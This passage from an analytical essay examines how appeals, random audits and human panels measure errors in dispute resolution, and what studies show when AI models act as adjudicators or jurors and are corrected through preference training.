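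Even where appeals are common, the share that succeed is a poor measure of how often the original decisions were wrong. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, a study of American state trials, found that appeal courts reversed 40.9 percent of the decisions that defendants appealed but only 21 percent of those that plaintiffs appealed. Trial courts may make more mistakes in favour of plaintiffs, appeal judges may be friendlier to defendants, or defendants may be better at choosing which cases to appeal. The study found some support for both judges' attitudes and case selection as explanations, so we can't infer from the gap how many trials went wrong on either side.

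### An easy appeal that British Columbia abolished

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) decides small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars online, along with disputes about condominiums, vehicle accidents and intimate images shared without consent. The tribunal's *About the CRT* page lists 59,740 claims from July 2016 to March 2026 and 11,957 final decisions by tribunal members. Most of the other claims ended because the parties withdrew or settled them or the respondent never answered. In one month in mid-2026, the tribunal received 906 new disputes, closed 848 and had about 9,900 still open.

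Until 2022, a party who lost a small claim at the Civil Resolution Tribunal could file a Notice of Objection, which cancelled the decision without anyone finding it wrong and let the parties continue in the Provincial Court. The tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022 2023* (2023) shows that parties objected to 17 percent of small claims decisions in the years before April 2020, 14 percent in the following year and 12 percent in the year after. The province then abolished the procedure for decisions issued after 30 June 2022.

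Since then, a losing party has had to ask the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is a judicial review?*, applicants must pay a filing fee and apply within 60 days, and they may have to pay costs if they lose. The court generally overturns a decision only for serious errors or unfairness. An applicant who wins may just get a new decision from the tribunal, which can go against them again.

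The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 18 applications for review of small claims, in a year with 1,081 final decisions on such claims. The share of decisions that losers challenged had fallen from 12 percent to under 2 percent in three years. Nothing suggests that the decisions had become that much more accurate. Some of the earlier objectors probably only wanted to delay payment, but others may have had a good case that wasn't worth taking to a higher court over a few thousand dollars.

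Across all types of claim, the tribunal counted 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/25 and 165 since it opened. It doesn't report how many succeeded. Its annual report summarises four court rulings, two that upheld the tribunal's decision and two that didn't, but these are selected examples and don't show how often courts overturn its decisions. Courts have since ruled both ways. Canadian Lawyer reports that a court set aside a decision about a driver's injuries and sent it back to the tribunal. In *Stein v. PS Motors Ltd*, Dickson dismissed a challenge that objected, among other things, to an adjudicator's reliance on human experience.

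One of the four summarised rulings concerned an inflatable hot tub on a condominium's roof-top balcony. The bylaws allowed patio furniture there, and the tribunal decided that the hot tub qualified. Some of its earlier decisions had treated an item as furniture if people could readily move it. A judge upheld the decision, but the Court of Appeal ruled against the owners, holding that this test led away from the ordinary meaning of the words. The appeal exposed a problem with the test used in earlier disputes, but anyone who had lost under it had 60 days to seek review, and for most of them that deadline would have passed long before.

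In another case, a condominium owner said the president of the building's council had approved some alterations. The tribunal ordered the owner to reverse them. The court sent the case back because the tribunal hadn't properly considered whether it needed an oral hearing to find out what the president had approved. The court held that when people represent themselves, the tribunal must consider whether an oral hearing is needed even if neither side asks for one. The ruling doesn't bind the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, but a documents-only process has the same weakness when a case depends on what someone said.

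The tribunal reviews one kind of decision itself. When a respondent doesn't answer a claim, the tribunal can decide the case without them, and the respondent can later ask it to cancel the decision. In 2024/25 it ruled on 83 such requests and granted 73, generally because the respondent had never received notice of the claim. It made 1,097 default and non-compliance decisions that year, and most of the people who lost may have had no defence. But someone who never received notice of a claim is less likely to know there is a decision they could ask the tribunal to cancel.

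### Paying for a larger jury

Kleros lets anyone appeal a ruling, and usually asks both sides to contribute to the fees for the next round. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one. Fees are per juror, so the total roughly doubles each round. The table uses a fee of $5 per juror, roughly what Schuh assumes in an example for a similar system.

| Jurors on the panel | Votes an attacker needs | Jurors' fees at $5 each | Chance of a correct result if each juror is right 60% of the time | Same, if each is right 40% of the time |
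|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $15 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 4 | $35 | 71% | 29% |
| 15 | 8 | $75 | 79% | 21% |
| 31 | 16 | $155 | 87% | 13% |

Larger panels are harder to bribe. They are also more accurate if jurors are usually right and make mistakes independently. If jurors are usually wrong, an appeal makes a wrong result more likely, as the last column shows.

The price also limits who can appeal. In the dispute over the $60 headphones, the second appeal would cost $75 in fees, more than the headphones themselves. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* notes that most parties won't appeal, or will stop after a few rounds, and counts this as an advantage because it avoids unnecessary work. That is true when the first panel was right, but the fee deters a buyer with a good case as well as one who just hates losing. If an attacker has bribed two of the first three jurors, the verdict stands unless someone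 pays for a panel of seven.

Other blockchain courts have set different prices. Aragon's *Appeals* describes successive panels of 9, 27 and 81 jurors and requires the appellant to put up three times the new panel's fees. At $5 per juror, that is $135 for the first appeal and $1,215 for the third. Schuh's design also requires a deposit but rewards successful appeals. In his example, the party who files the dispute pays $15 for three jurors and another $5 that goes to an appellant who gets the ruling changed. Such a reward encourages people to appeal decisions they think are wrong, although $5 is small compared with the cost of a seven-person panel.

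Kleros's appeals can also influence how the first jurors vote, because everyone's payment depends on the final ruling. In the earlier example, the juror who believed in A but expected the others to choose B received 18 fewer tokens on average by voting for A than by voting for B. If appeals reverse a share *r* of the rulings for B and none of those for A, voting for A brings an average of −9.2 + 19.2*r* tokens, and voting for B brings 8.8 − 28.8*r*. The juror does better by voting for A once *r* exceeds 37.5 percent.

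According to Nethermind, this threshold is lower because a juror who was alone in voting for the eventual winner collects all the fees and lost deposits from that round. With fees of 10 tokens per juror and deposits of 20, the juror collects 70 tokens and the threshold falls to about 20 percent, which is still far above the appeal rate on Taobao. Appeals can encourage jurors to vote for what they believe, but only if losers with good cases appeal often enough for jurors to expect it.

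A language model has no deposit or reputation to lose, so in a hybrid system the prospect of an appeal can only affect the people who review its drafts and the institution that employs them.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions before an independent body certified by a national regulator. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. It charges users nothing, so cost is much less of an obstacle than on Kleros. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre issued 10,285 decisions, after an average of 65 days.

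| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre decides for the user by default when the platform doesn't send the material within 30 days. It overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of the cases it could review, or 88 percent counting default decisions. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gave a figure of more than three-quarters for the centre's first report, and default decisions very probably raised that figure too.

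Nobody knows who was right in the default cases, so the share of disputed decisions that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 percent, if the platforms were right in all of those cases, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in all of them. Most default cases concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had enough material to review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about 35 percent of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension.

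Winning by default often does little for the user, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. The centre receives complaints every week from people who feel let down by the process. It also lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. In more than 1,000 cases brought by three civil society organisations, it knows of only a handful in which the platform carried out the decision. Because platforms can ignore a reversal, it gives them little reason to moderate more carefully.

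Those organisations have still used appeals to find patterns. digiQ, a Slovak group, submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants, Muslims and others. The centre found that 84 percent of the posts it reviewed broke the platform's rules. Most had either got past the automated filters or never been assessed by the platform. digiQ chose posts that looked like violations, so 84 percent isn't the error rate for Slovak content. But a platform can get a good idea of where to look from many similar mistakes in one language, which it couldn't get from one user's complaint about one post. The centre passed examples from digiQ and the other two organisations to the European Commission and the board of national regulators for a report on systemic risks.

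### How many errors reach an appeal?

Suppose a hybrid adjudicator makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Appeals come from 10 percent of the people who wrongly lost and 1 percent of those who rightly lost. That makes 50 appeals from the first group and 95 from the second, or 145 in total. Reviewers who never make a mistake would reverse the 50 wrong decisions. The institution would see about 34 percent of its appeals succeed, but the other 450 errors would remain.

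Reversals can fall while the system gets worse. Suppose a new version of the AI makes 1,000 mistakes but explains its decisions so persuasively that only 3 percent of the people who wrongly lost file an appeal. If 1 percent of the 9,000 people who rightly lost still appeal, there are 120 appeals and 30 reversals. The number of errors has doubled, but reversals have fallen from 50 to 30 and the success rate of appeals from 34 to 25 percent.

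A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains. If the institution picked 400 of the original 10,000 cases at random and had people decide them again, it would expect to find about 20 errors, or 5 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. Reliably detecting an improvement from 5 percent to 4 would take a much larger sample, more than 6,000 cases for each version of the AI.

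Audits don't have to be very expensive. The Civil Resolution Tribunal spends an average of 1,287 Canadian dollars per dispute on direct work such as staff salaries, and 2,109 dollars including overheads. Deciding 400 cases again at the direct rate would cost about 515,000 dollars, or 2.4 percent of the full cost of handling 10,000 disputes. The real figure would be higher, because most of the tribunal's disputes end without a final decision and so take less work than the ones an auditor would decide.

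Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise 90 percent of the wrong decisions but reject 5 percent of the right ones, they will flag 18 of the 20 wrong decisions in the sample and 19 right ones. The estimated error rate would then be about 9 percent instead of 5. An institution could reduce this problem by having two people decide each audited case separately and sending their disagreements to a third. In disputes like the one over the headphones, even a careful audit measures only how often experienced people disagree with the original decision.

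### When companies appeal more often

Companies that appear in many cases have staff who read every decision and know the appeal deadlines. Suppose 250 of the 500 errors are against companies and 250 are against consumers, and that companies appeal 40 percent of the errors against them while consumers appeal 5 percent.

| | Errors against companies | Errors against consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 250 | 250 |
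| Corrected on appeal | 100 | About 12 |
| Remaining | 150 | About 238 |

The original decisions favoured neither side, and the reviewers made no mistakes. But the appeals still tilted the system towards companies, because about 61 percent of the errors that remain afterwards are against consumers.

Training the AI on these reversals would spread the imbalance to later cases, because 100 of the roughly 112 corrections favor the company. A developer who knew how often each side appealed could compensate by counting each company correction 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.40) and each consumer correction 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05), which gives both sides a weight of 250. But only an audit or something like it can reveal how many wronged consumers never appealed. Counting each consumer correction 20 times could also let a dozen unusual cases have a large effect on the model.

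Reversals make a poor training set even when both sides appeal equally often. They include none of the decisions the AI got right, so a model trained only on them might learn to change answers that should stay the same. If many reversed cases contain blurry photographs, the model may learn to treat every blurry photograph as unreliable, because the training data leaves out the thousands of similar cases the AI decided correctly. Adding the 95 unsuccessful appeals from the first example would help, but these also come only from people who chose to appeal. A random audit sample includes both right and wrong decisions in roughly their true proportions.

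A reversal doesn't always mean that the other side should have won, either. The court in the condominium case decided that the tribunal should have considered a hearing, not that the owner had permission for all the alterations. At Appeals Centre Europe, 81 percent of the decisions in the user's favour were defaults, in which nobody had reviewed the content. A model trained on these defaults as ordinary corrections would learn to treat posts as acceptable when the platform simply hadn't sent them for review. Institutions should therefore record the reason for each reversal and use only reversals based on the merits to train a model to predict which side should win.

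### What an appeal from a hybrid system needs

A losing party needs reasons specific enough to challenge. If the only reason the drywall firm gets is that the evidence was insufficient, it can do little except repeat its argument. If the reason is that nobody signed a change order, the firm can point to the site manager's text message and ask why the award doesn't mention it. A model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the firm can still check them against the contract and the evidence.

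The appeal reviewer also needs the AI's draft and a record of every edit. The AI may have left the text message out of its list of issues, or the arbitrator may have deleted it. The award would look the same either way, but in the first case the developer should fix the model, and in the second the institution should talk to the arbitrator. The record would also show whether an arbitrator approves every draft within minutes.

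To avoid anchoring, the reviewer should read the parties' own submissions, without the AI's summary, and write down a provisional decision before opening the award, the draft and the edits to see where and why the results differ. This takes almost as long as deciding a new case. It may be worth paying for when a firm has lost $40,000, but not when the dispute is over a pair of headphones. For very small claims, a marketplace could offer a free, quick review by one employee who hasn't seen the original result, and use random audits to find errors that buyers and sellers don't report.

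When an appeal reveals a fault in the model, the institution should look for other cases with the same fault. Suppose the AI reads a date written as 3/4 as 4 March when the parties meant 3 April. The institution finds 300 past cases that depended on such dates, 60 of which were decided wrongly. If 10 percent of the losers in those 60 cases appealed, appeals would correct six. The institution could correct the other 54 by reopening them itself, without waiting for the losers to notice. It could run the repaired model on the old files to find results that change, then have people decide those cases again.

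Reopening decisions affected by a software fault requires keeping the case files and a record of which version of the model handled each one, which conflicts with promises to delete case data soon after a dispute ends. Parties would also have to accept in advance that the institution might reopen a decision within, say, a year. A winner who has already spent the money could fairly object to repaying it when the fault was in someone else's software. The institution could compensate the loser itself, but it would then have a financial reason not to find faults, so someone outside the institution should choose which cases to audit.

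## Do AI models decide cases as human panels do?

An institution that updates its AI model can change who wins, even if nothing was wrong with the old version. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros measured this in 2026 in a test of 99 customer disputes, which they describe on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog. Kleros jurors had already decided the disputes, which came from the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and concerned matters such as unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and contested charges. The researchers gave each model the rules the jurors had used and had it decide for the customer or for Lemon.

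| Model | Ruled for the customer | Ruled for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The researchers conclude that models can have "opposite leanings", which overstates the result, since all three ruled for Lemon in at least 85 cases. They don't report how many customers the human jurors ruled for, only that Opus 4.7's total was closer to the jurors' total than ChatGPT's was. The jurors must therefore have ruled for at least nine customers, but the number could be 10 or 30. Even if the jurors also ruled for 14 customers, Opus 4.7 might have picked different ones.

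Customers probably lose so often partly because Lemon screens the claims before jurors see them. Kleros explains that Lemon proposes the procedure only after its customer service department has rejected a claim and the customer has objected. By then, Lemon has presumably paid most of the claims it found convincing.

### A stricter burden of proof

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reached the same result in 88 of the 99 cases. In ten of the other eleven, the customer won under Opus 4.7 and lost under Opus 4.8.

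One of these cases concerned a charge of about 60 dollars on a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. The customer denied making the payment, and Lemon produced no authentication records linking the customer to it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that the charge looked more like the result of a data breach at another company than of a proven failure by Lemon.

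The two versions differed on who should lose when neither side can prove what happened, which lawyers call the burden of proof. Opus 4.8 put that burden on the customer more consistently, and also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. Putting the burden on the customer may be the wrong rule, even if it is applied consistently. In the United States, for example, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed electronic payment. The bank has the authentication records, and a customer can hardly prove that they didn't authorise a payment. An institution could help prevent such shifts between model versions by stating in its rules who must prove what.

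Chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the change. If the eleven changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about once in 85 tests. The size of the change is much less certain, because there were only 99 cases and all of them came from one company. Sampling error alone means that an update like this could plausibly alter 6 to 19 percent of decisions.

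The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Kleros sells companies decisions by human jurors, so it benefits if single models look unreliable. The researchers recommend panels of several models, and Kleros has launched the Automated Curation Court, which uses AI agents as jurors. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but people with no stake in Kleros should repeat the test on more cases.

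### High agreement when one side nearly always wins

The two versions of Claude agreed in 89 percent of cases, mostly because 84 customers lost under both. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, only four also won under Opus 4.8.

Agreement will look high when one side wins nearly every case. The three hypothetical models in the table each agree with a human panel in 950 of 1,000 cases.

| | Customers who win before the panel | Customers who win before the model | Customers who win before both | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
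|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model always rules for the company | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| The model finds half of the panel's winning customers | 50 | 50 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Customers win half of all cases | 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. To find the chance agreement, imagine that each adjudicator rules for the customer as often as it does now, but in cases picked at random. Kappa is then

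κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two adjudicators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For the two versions of Claude, the expected chance agreement is (14/99 × 5/99) + (85/99 × 94/99), or about 82 percent. They agreed in 89 percent of cases, so kappa is about 0.37. The versions before and after the update therefore reached only about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

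When one outcome is rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so it is misleading to compare a kappa from Lemon's disputes with one from a marketplace where customers win half the time. An institution that reports agreement should publish how many cases both adjudicators decided for each side, and how many they disagreed on in each direction, so that readers can calculate whichever measure of agreement they prefer.

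Even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the decisions were right, since the panel and the model could both wrongly put the burden of proof on customers. A low kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second human panel would agree with the first. Taobao's jurors voted with the majority of their colleagues about 76 percent of the time, so perfect agreement with any one panel is unreasonable to expect. If panelists see the AI's draft before they decide, as reviewers in hybrid systems do, high agreement may only show that they relied on it.

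### Models and disputed Polymarket bets

The same problem affects the largest comparison between AI models and a system that pays its voters. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models answer 259 disputed Polymarket questions and compared the answers with the official results. They ran each model three times per question and took its most common answer.

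DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official result in 232 markets, or 90 percent. Qwen Max matched it in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228 and GPT-4o in 203. A version of GPT-4o built for web search had the fewest matches, with 185, or 71 percent. Wen and colleagues conclude that models can approximate UMA's decisions and that even the weakest did much better than chance.

That conclusion depends on the share of the 259 markets that ended in "yes", which the study doesn't report. If half did, and the best model answered "yes" equally often, its kappa would be about 0.79. If 90 percent of the markets had the same answer, and the model gave that answer equally often, its kappa would be about 0.42, and a program that always gave that answer would have matched the model's accuracy. The study also doesn't break down the misses by subject or by type of ambiguity, so developers can't learn from it which disputes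 to keep away from a model.

Some of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote. Wen and colleagues included every market that someone disputed at least once and that later closed, but UMA's token holders vote only after a second dispute. Without a second dispute, the model only had to match an answer that everyone had come to accept, which is probably easier than predicting a contested vote.

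The models could also search the web. The researchers told them to use only information from before the decision, but a search can easily return a later article that reveals the result. Even earlier pages may contain the market's odds and the arguments of people who planned to vote. A model could match UMA's decision by inferring which way the voters were leaning, much as the voters do.

UMA's rulings are, in any case, a questionable standard for judging whether a model is right. In one disputed market, traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA decided that this was not a suit. A model that answered "yes" would count as wrong, though many people would agree with it. A model would also count as wrong if it said that Ukraine had not agreed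 to a minerals deal in March 2025, because one large token holder swung that vote to "yes".

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether someone would later dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets were disputed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time, and GPT-4o only 40 percent. Newer versions released since then may do better. But designers of a hybrid system who plan to send difficult cases to people shouldn't assume that a model can identify those cases from the wording of the rules.

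### Do models follow the law more strictly than judges?

Comparisons with professional judges raise a different question, because judges sometimes depart from the rules on purpose. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

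GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, without success. They call it a formalist, meaning it applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

In a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. The AI models made no mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture. Posner still doubts that this makes them better judges, and asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, the study argues that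 human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that a model that decides like a student must be worse than a human judge unless students are better judges than professionals.

This argument assumes that the judges departed from the rules for good reasons, which the war crimes experiment can't show. A judge who is lenient towards a likeable defendant may be correcting an unjust rule or may be biased. In the drywall dispute, the contractor would rightly object if the firm won because its owner seemed nice. But the firm could equally object if the adjudicator stopped at the missing signature and never considered whether the site manager had waived that requirement. Contract law itself allows for waiver, so a good formalist would consider it too.

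Newer models are less rigid than GPT-4o's results suggest. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote three judgments: the one the court had given, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on legal grounds the case didn't support. The researchers then had models decide 128 cases and checked which of the three judgments was closest to each model's outcome and sentence.

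| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |

These models usually came closest to the court's decision. When they differed from it, they were too rigid about three-quarters of the time, so some of the formalism remains. Three smaller models with publicly available parameters differed from the court far more often, and about two-thirds of those differing decisions relied on unsupported grounds.

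Tu and colleagues also got one of those smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B, to decide more like the courts without retraining it. They had separate agents establish the facts for each element of the offence, then gave the model notes on how courts had treated similar circumstances. The share of its judgments closest to the court's rose from 55 to 85 percent. Without the notes, its misses shifted towards the rigid judgment. Posner and Saran's prompts had failed to make GPT-4o less rigid, so telling a model what courts do may work better than telling it to be more human, although the models and cases were very different.

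The results may overstate how closely the models match human decisions. The cases are real and their recordings were public, so the training data may have included some of the outcomes, even though the researchers changed the participants' names. Results on criminal sentencing are also a poor guide to how models would decide a customer's claim for a 60-dollar refund.

### Models as mock jurors

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault case, with AI models in place of the human jurors. They gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same trial transcript and varied the defendant's race and status, the number of accusers and the delay before the assault was reported.

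On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64 percent, compared with 59 percent for people. Yet the models voted to convict in only 21 percent of cases, and people in 49 percent. The models apparently applied a higher standard of proof. Adjudicators who assess the evidence similarly can reach different results if they require different amounts of proof, as happened with the two versions of Claude in the Lemon test.

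The models shared some of the human jurors' biases. Both were harsher on white defendants and on defendants with several accusers. The models also convicted more readily when the accuser had reported the assault after five years instead of 35, but the length of the delay hardly affected the human jurors.

Sun and colleagues found that the models' estimates of guilt varied much less than people's, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points compared with 22 to 32. They count this as greater consistency, but the comparison is not quite fair because the human figure measures how much different people disagree, while each model's figure comes from running the same model repeatedly. One person who read the same transcript 30 times would probably be consistent too. Consistency also doesn't help a defendant if the model makes the same mistake every time.

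Newer models also differ from people, but not all in the same direction. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked several hundred people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then had three models answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education as the real participants. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the evidence 2.34 points too low and Gemini 2.5 rated it 0.81 points too high. GPT-4.1 came closest when errors were measured by size regardless of direction. Its average error was 2.52 points, close to the 2.03 points by which a typical person differed from the group average.

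*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), the largest of these studies, had no human jurors. Instead, 20 models played jurors of different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each simulated juror decided with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model, but it made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models. The jurors were also more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own.

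Wu notes that psychologists have reported similar patterns in human juries. But GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the statements and the jurors' profiles, and it may have written people who behave as the psychology literature describes. Models playing jurors with strong political views may also act out those views more than real jurors would. The difference between models is more useful to an institution. The same statements lowered the average severity of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts by 0.55 points on a 15-point scale and raised Qwen3's by 0.59.

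### What a panel of models can correct

The Kleros researchers propose to deal with such differences by having several models, perhaps dozens, decide each case, since models cost much less than arbitrators. They compare this to ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot would hear a case. They also ask whether parties would no longer need to challenge a model if panels were large, because the biases of individual models would cancel out.

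Averaging helps when models err in opposite directions. In Harrington and Stillwell's study, the average of Claude's and Gemini's ratings would have been 0.77 points too low, which is much more accurate than Claude's ratings alone but barely more accurate than Gemini's. Averaging would not have helped a panel made up only of models that err in the same direction as Claude.

The choice of members matters even more when models disagree about principle. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. All the models correctly worked out when breaking the contract would pay. GPT-5 then recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro in 71 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 4 percent. If their answers were independent, a majority of the three would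 recommend breaking the contract about 72 percent of the time. If a second model that recommended it as rarely as Claude replaced Gemini, the figure would drop to about 8 percent. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, tested advice rather than adjudication, but whoever chose the models for a panel of adjudicators would also largely determine its decisions.

As with Taobao's juries, adding models to a panel doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Suppose each model gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. If the mistakes are independent, a majority of three models will be wrong in about 3. But suppose that in 6 of those 10 cases all the models are wrong because they read an ambiguous clause the company's way. A panel of three will then be wrong in 6 or 7 cases, and a panel of 50 will still be wrong in 6. The parties would need a right to challenge the panel for those cases.

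Models from different companies may make the same mistakes for several reasons. One is that their developers train them on much of the same public text, including published court opinions. Posner argues that these opinions contain only the "official story" of how judges decide, and leave out what really influenced them.

The criminal cases collected by Tu and colleagues give only partial evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. All four commercial models erred more often toward rigidity, which suggests a shared leaning, although Gemini's 7 to 5 split could easily be chance. A panel's value depends on whether its models miss the same cases, which Tu and colleagues don't report. GPT-5.6 missed 8 cases, Gemini 12 and Grok 13. If the misses were independent, at least two of these three models would miss the same case in only about 3 of the 128 cases. If the same cases were hard for all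 three, so that Grok missed every case that Gemini did, this would happen in at least 12 cases, and a panel deciding by majority would do worse than GPT-5.6 alone.

If ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude had voted as a panel on the 99 Lemon cases, customers would have won between four and seven of them. The exact number depends on which three cases ChatGPT decided for the customer. The human jurors ruled for the customer in at least nine. The panel would have outvoted Opus 4.7 in at least half of the 14 cases where Opus sided with the customer, whether or not Opus was right.

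Running one model many times is an even weaker safeguard. In the Polymarket test, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 249 of the 259 markets. It disagreed with the official result in 28 of the 259, including at least 18 where it gave the same answer every time.

Letting the models discuss a case would make them even less independent. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes an October 2025 mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated on a robbery case based on a real one from North Carolina and unanimously acquitted the defendant. In the real case, according to the school's magazine, the judge convicted the defendant and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Nobody can tell from one case who was right. But once the models have read each other's arguments, three votes for acquittal are weaker evidence than three separate decisions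 would be, just as a juror's vote is weaker evidence if the juror has already seen the tally.

An institution that wants a panel of AI models could have each candidate model decide the same few hundred test files separately, and have people decide them without seeing the models' answers. It could then choose models that make mistakes on different files. Disagreement among them would be a useful reason to send a case to a person. But the models will agree when they all make the same mistake, so people would also have to decide a random sample of the unanimous cases.

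## What does a model learn when human panels correct it?

Before a panel's corrections can change a model, the developer has to turn them into numbers. This takes several steps, and each one can leave out something the panel knew or add something it never decided.

### From votes to a new version of the model

Suppose ten reviewers in the headphones dispute compare draft A, which refunds the full 60 dollars, with draft B, which refunds 20, and six prefer A. The developer stores each vote as a pair, with the draft the reviewer chose and the one they rejected. An edit can also become a pair, with the reviewer's corrected version as the chosen draft and the model's original as the rejected one.

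The developer then fits the reward model to these pairs. To connect its scores with the votes, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A 60–40 panel split corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and a 95–5 split to about 2.94. The training program adjusts the reward model's parameters until the model's predictions fit the votes as well as possible. The same parameters score every draft, so votes about worn ear pads also affect the scores in a dispute over a scratched kettle.

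Finally, the developer adjusts the adjudicator to write drafts with high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in an idealised version of this step, a draft's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the adjustment favours high scores. If the adjudicator used to write A and B equally often and β is 1, it will now write A 60 percent of the time, as often as the panel prefers it. If β is 5, it will write A 88 percent of the time. Some developers instead have the model write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, so A is always chosen over B.

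A model can therefore learn exactly how divided a panel was and still decide nearly every such case the same way. An institution may want this consistency, because it would struggle to defend giving full refunds to a random 60 percent of buyers with identical complaints. But when four reviewers in ten disagree with the majority, the system should at least refer the case to a person.

### Why vote shares matter

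If the developer stores only the winner of each vote, the fit in a single case keeps improving as the difference between the scores grows, and only the other cases and the limits of training restrict that growth. Over many similar cases, a panel of 13 whose members each have a 60 percent chance of preferring A will choose A 77 percent of the time. A reward model trained on those results would exaggerate the difference between the scores, learning about 1.2 instead of 0.41. With β at 5, the adjudicator would write A in more than 99 percent of cases.

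In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what developers lose by discarding disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use five-point scales to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models to write less toxic answers, combining the ratings in five ways.

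| How the researchers combined the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

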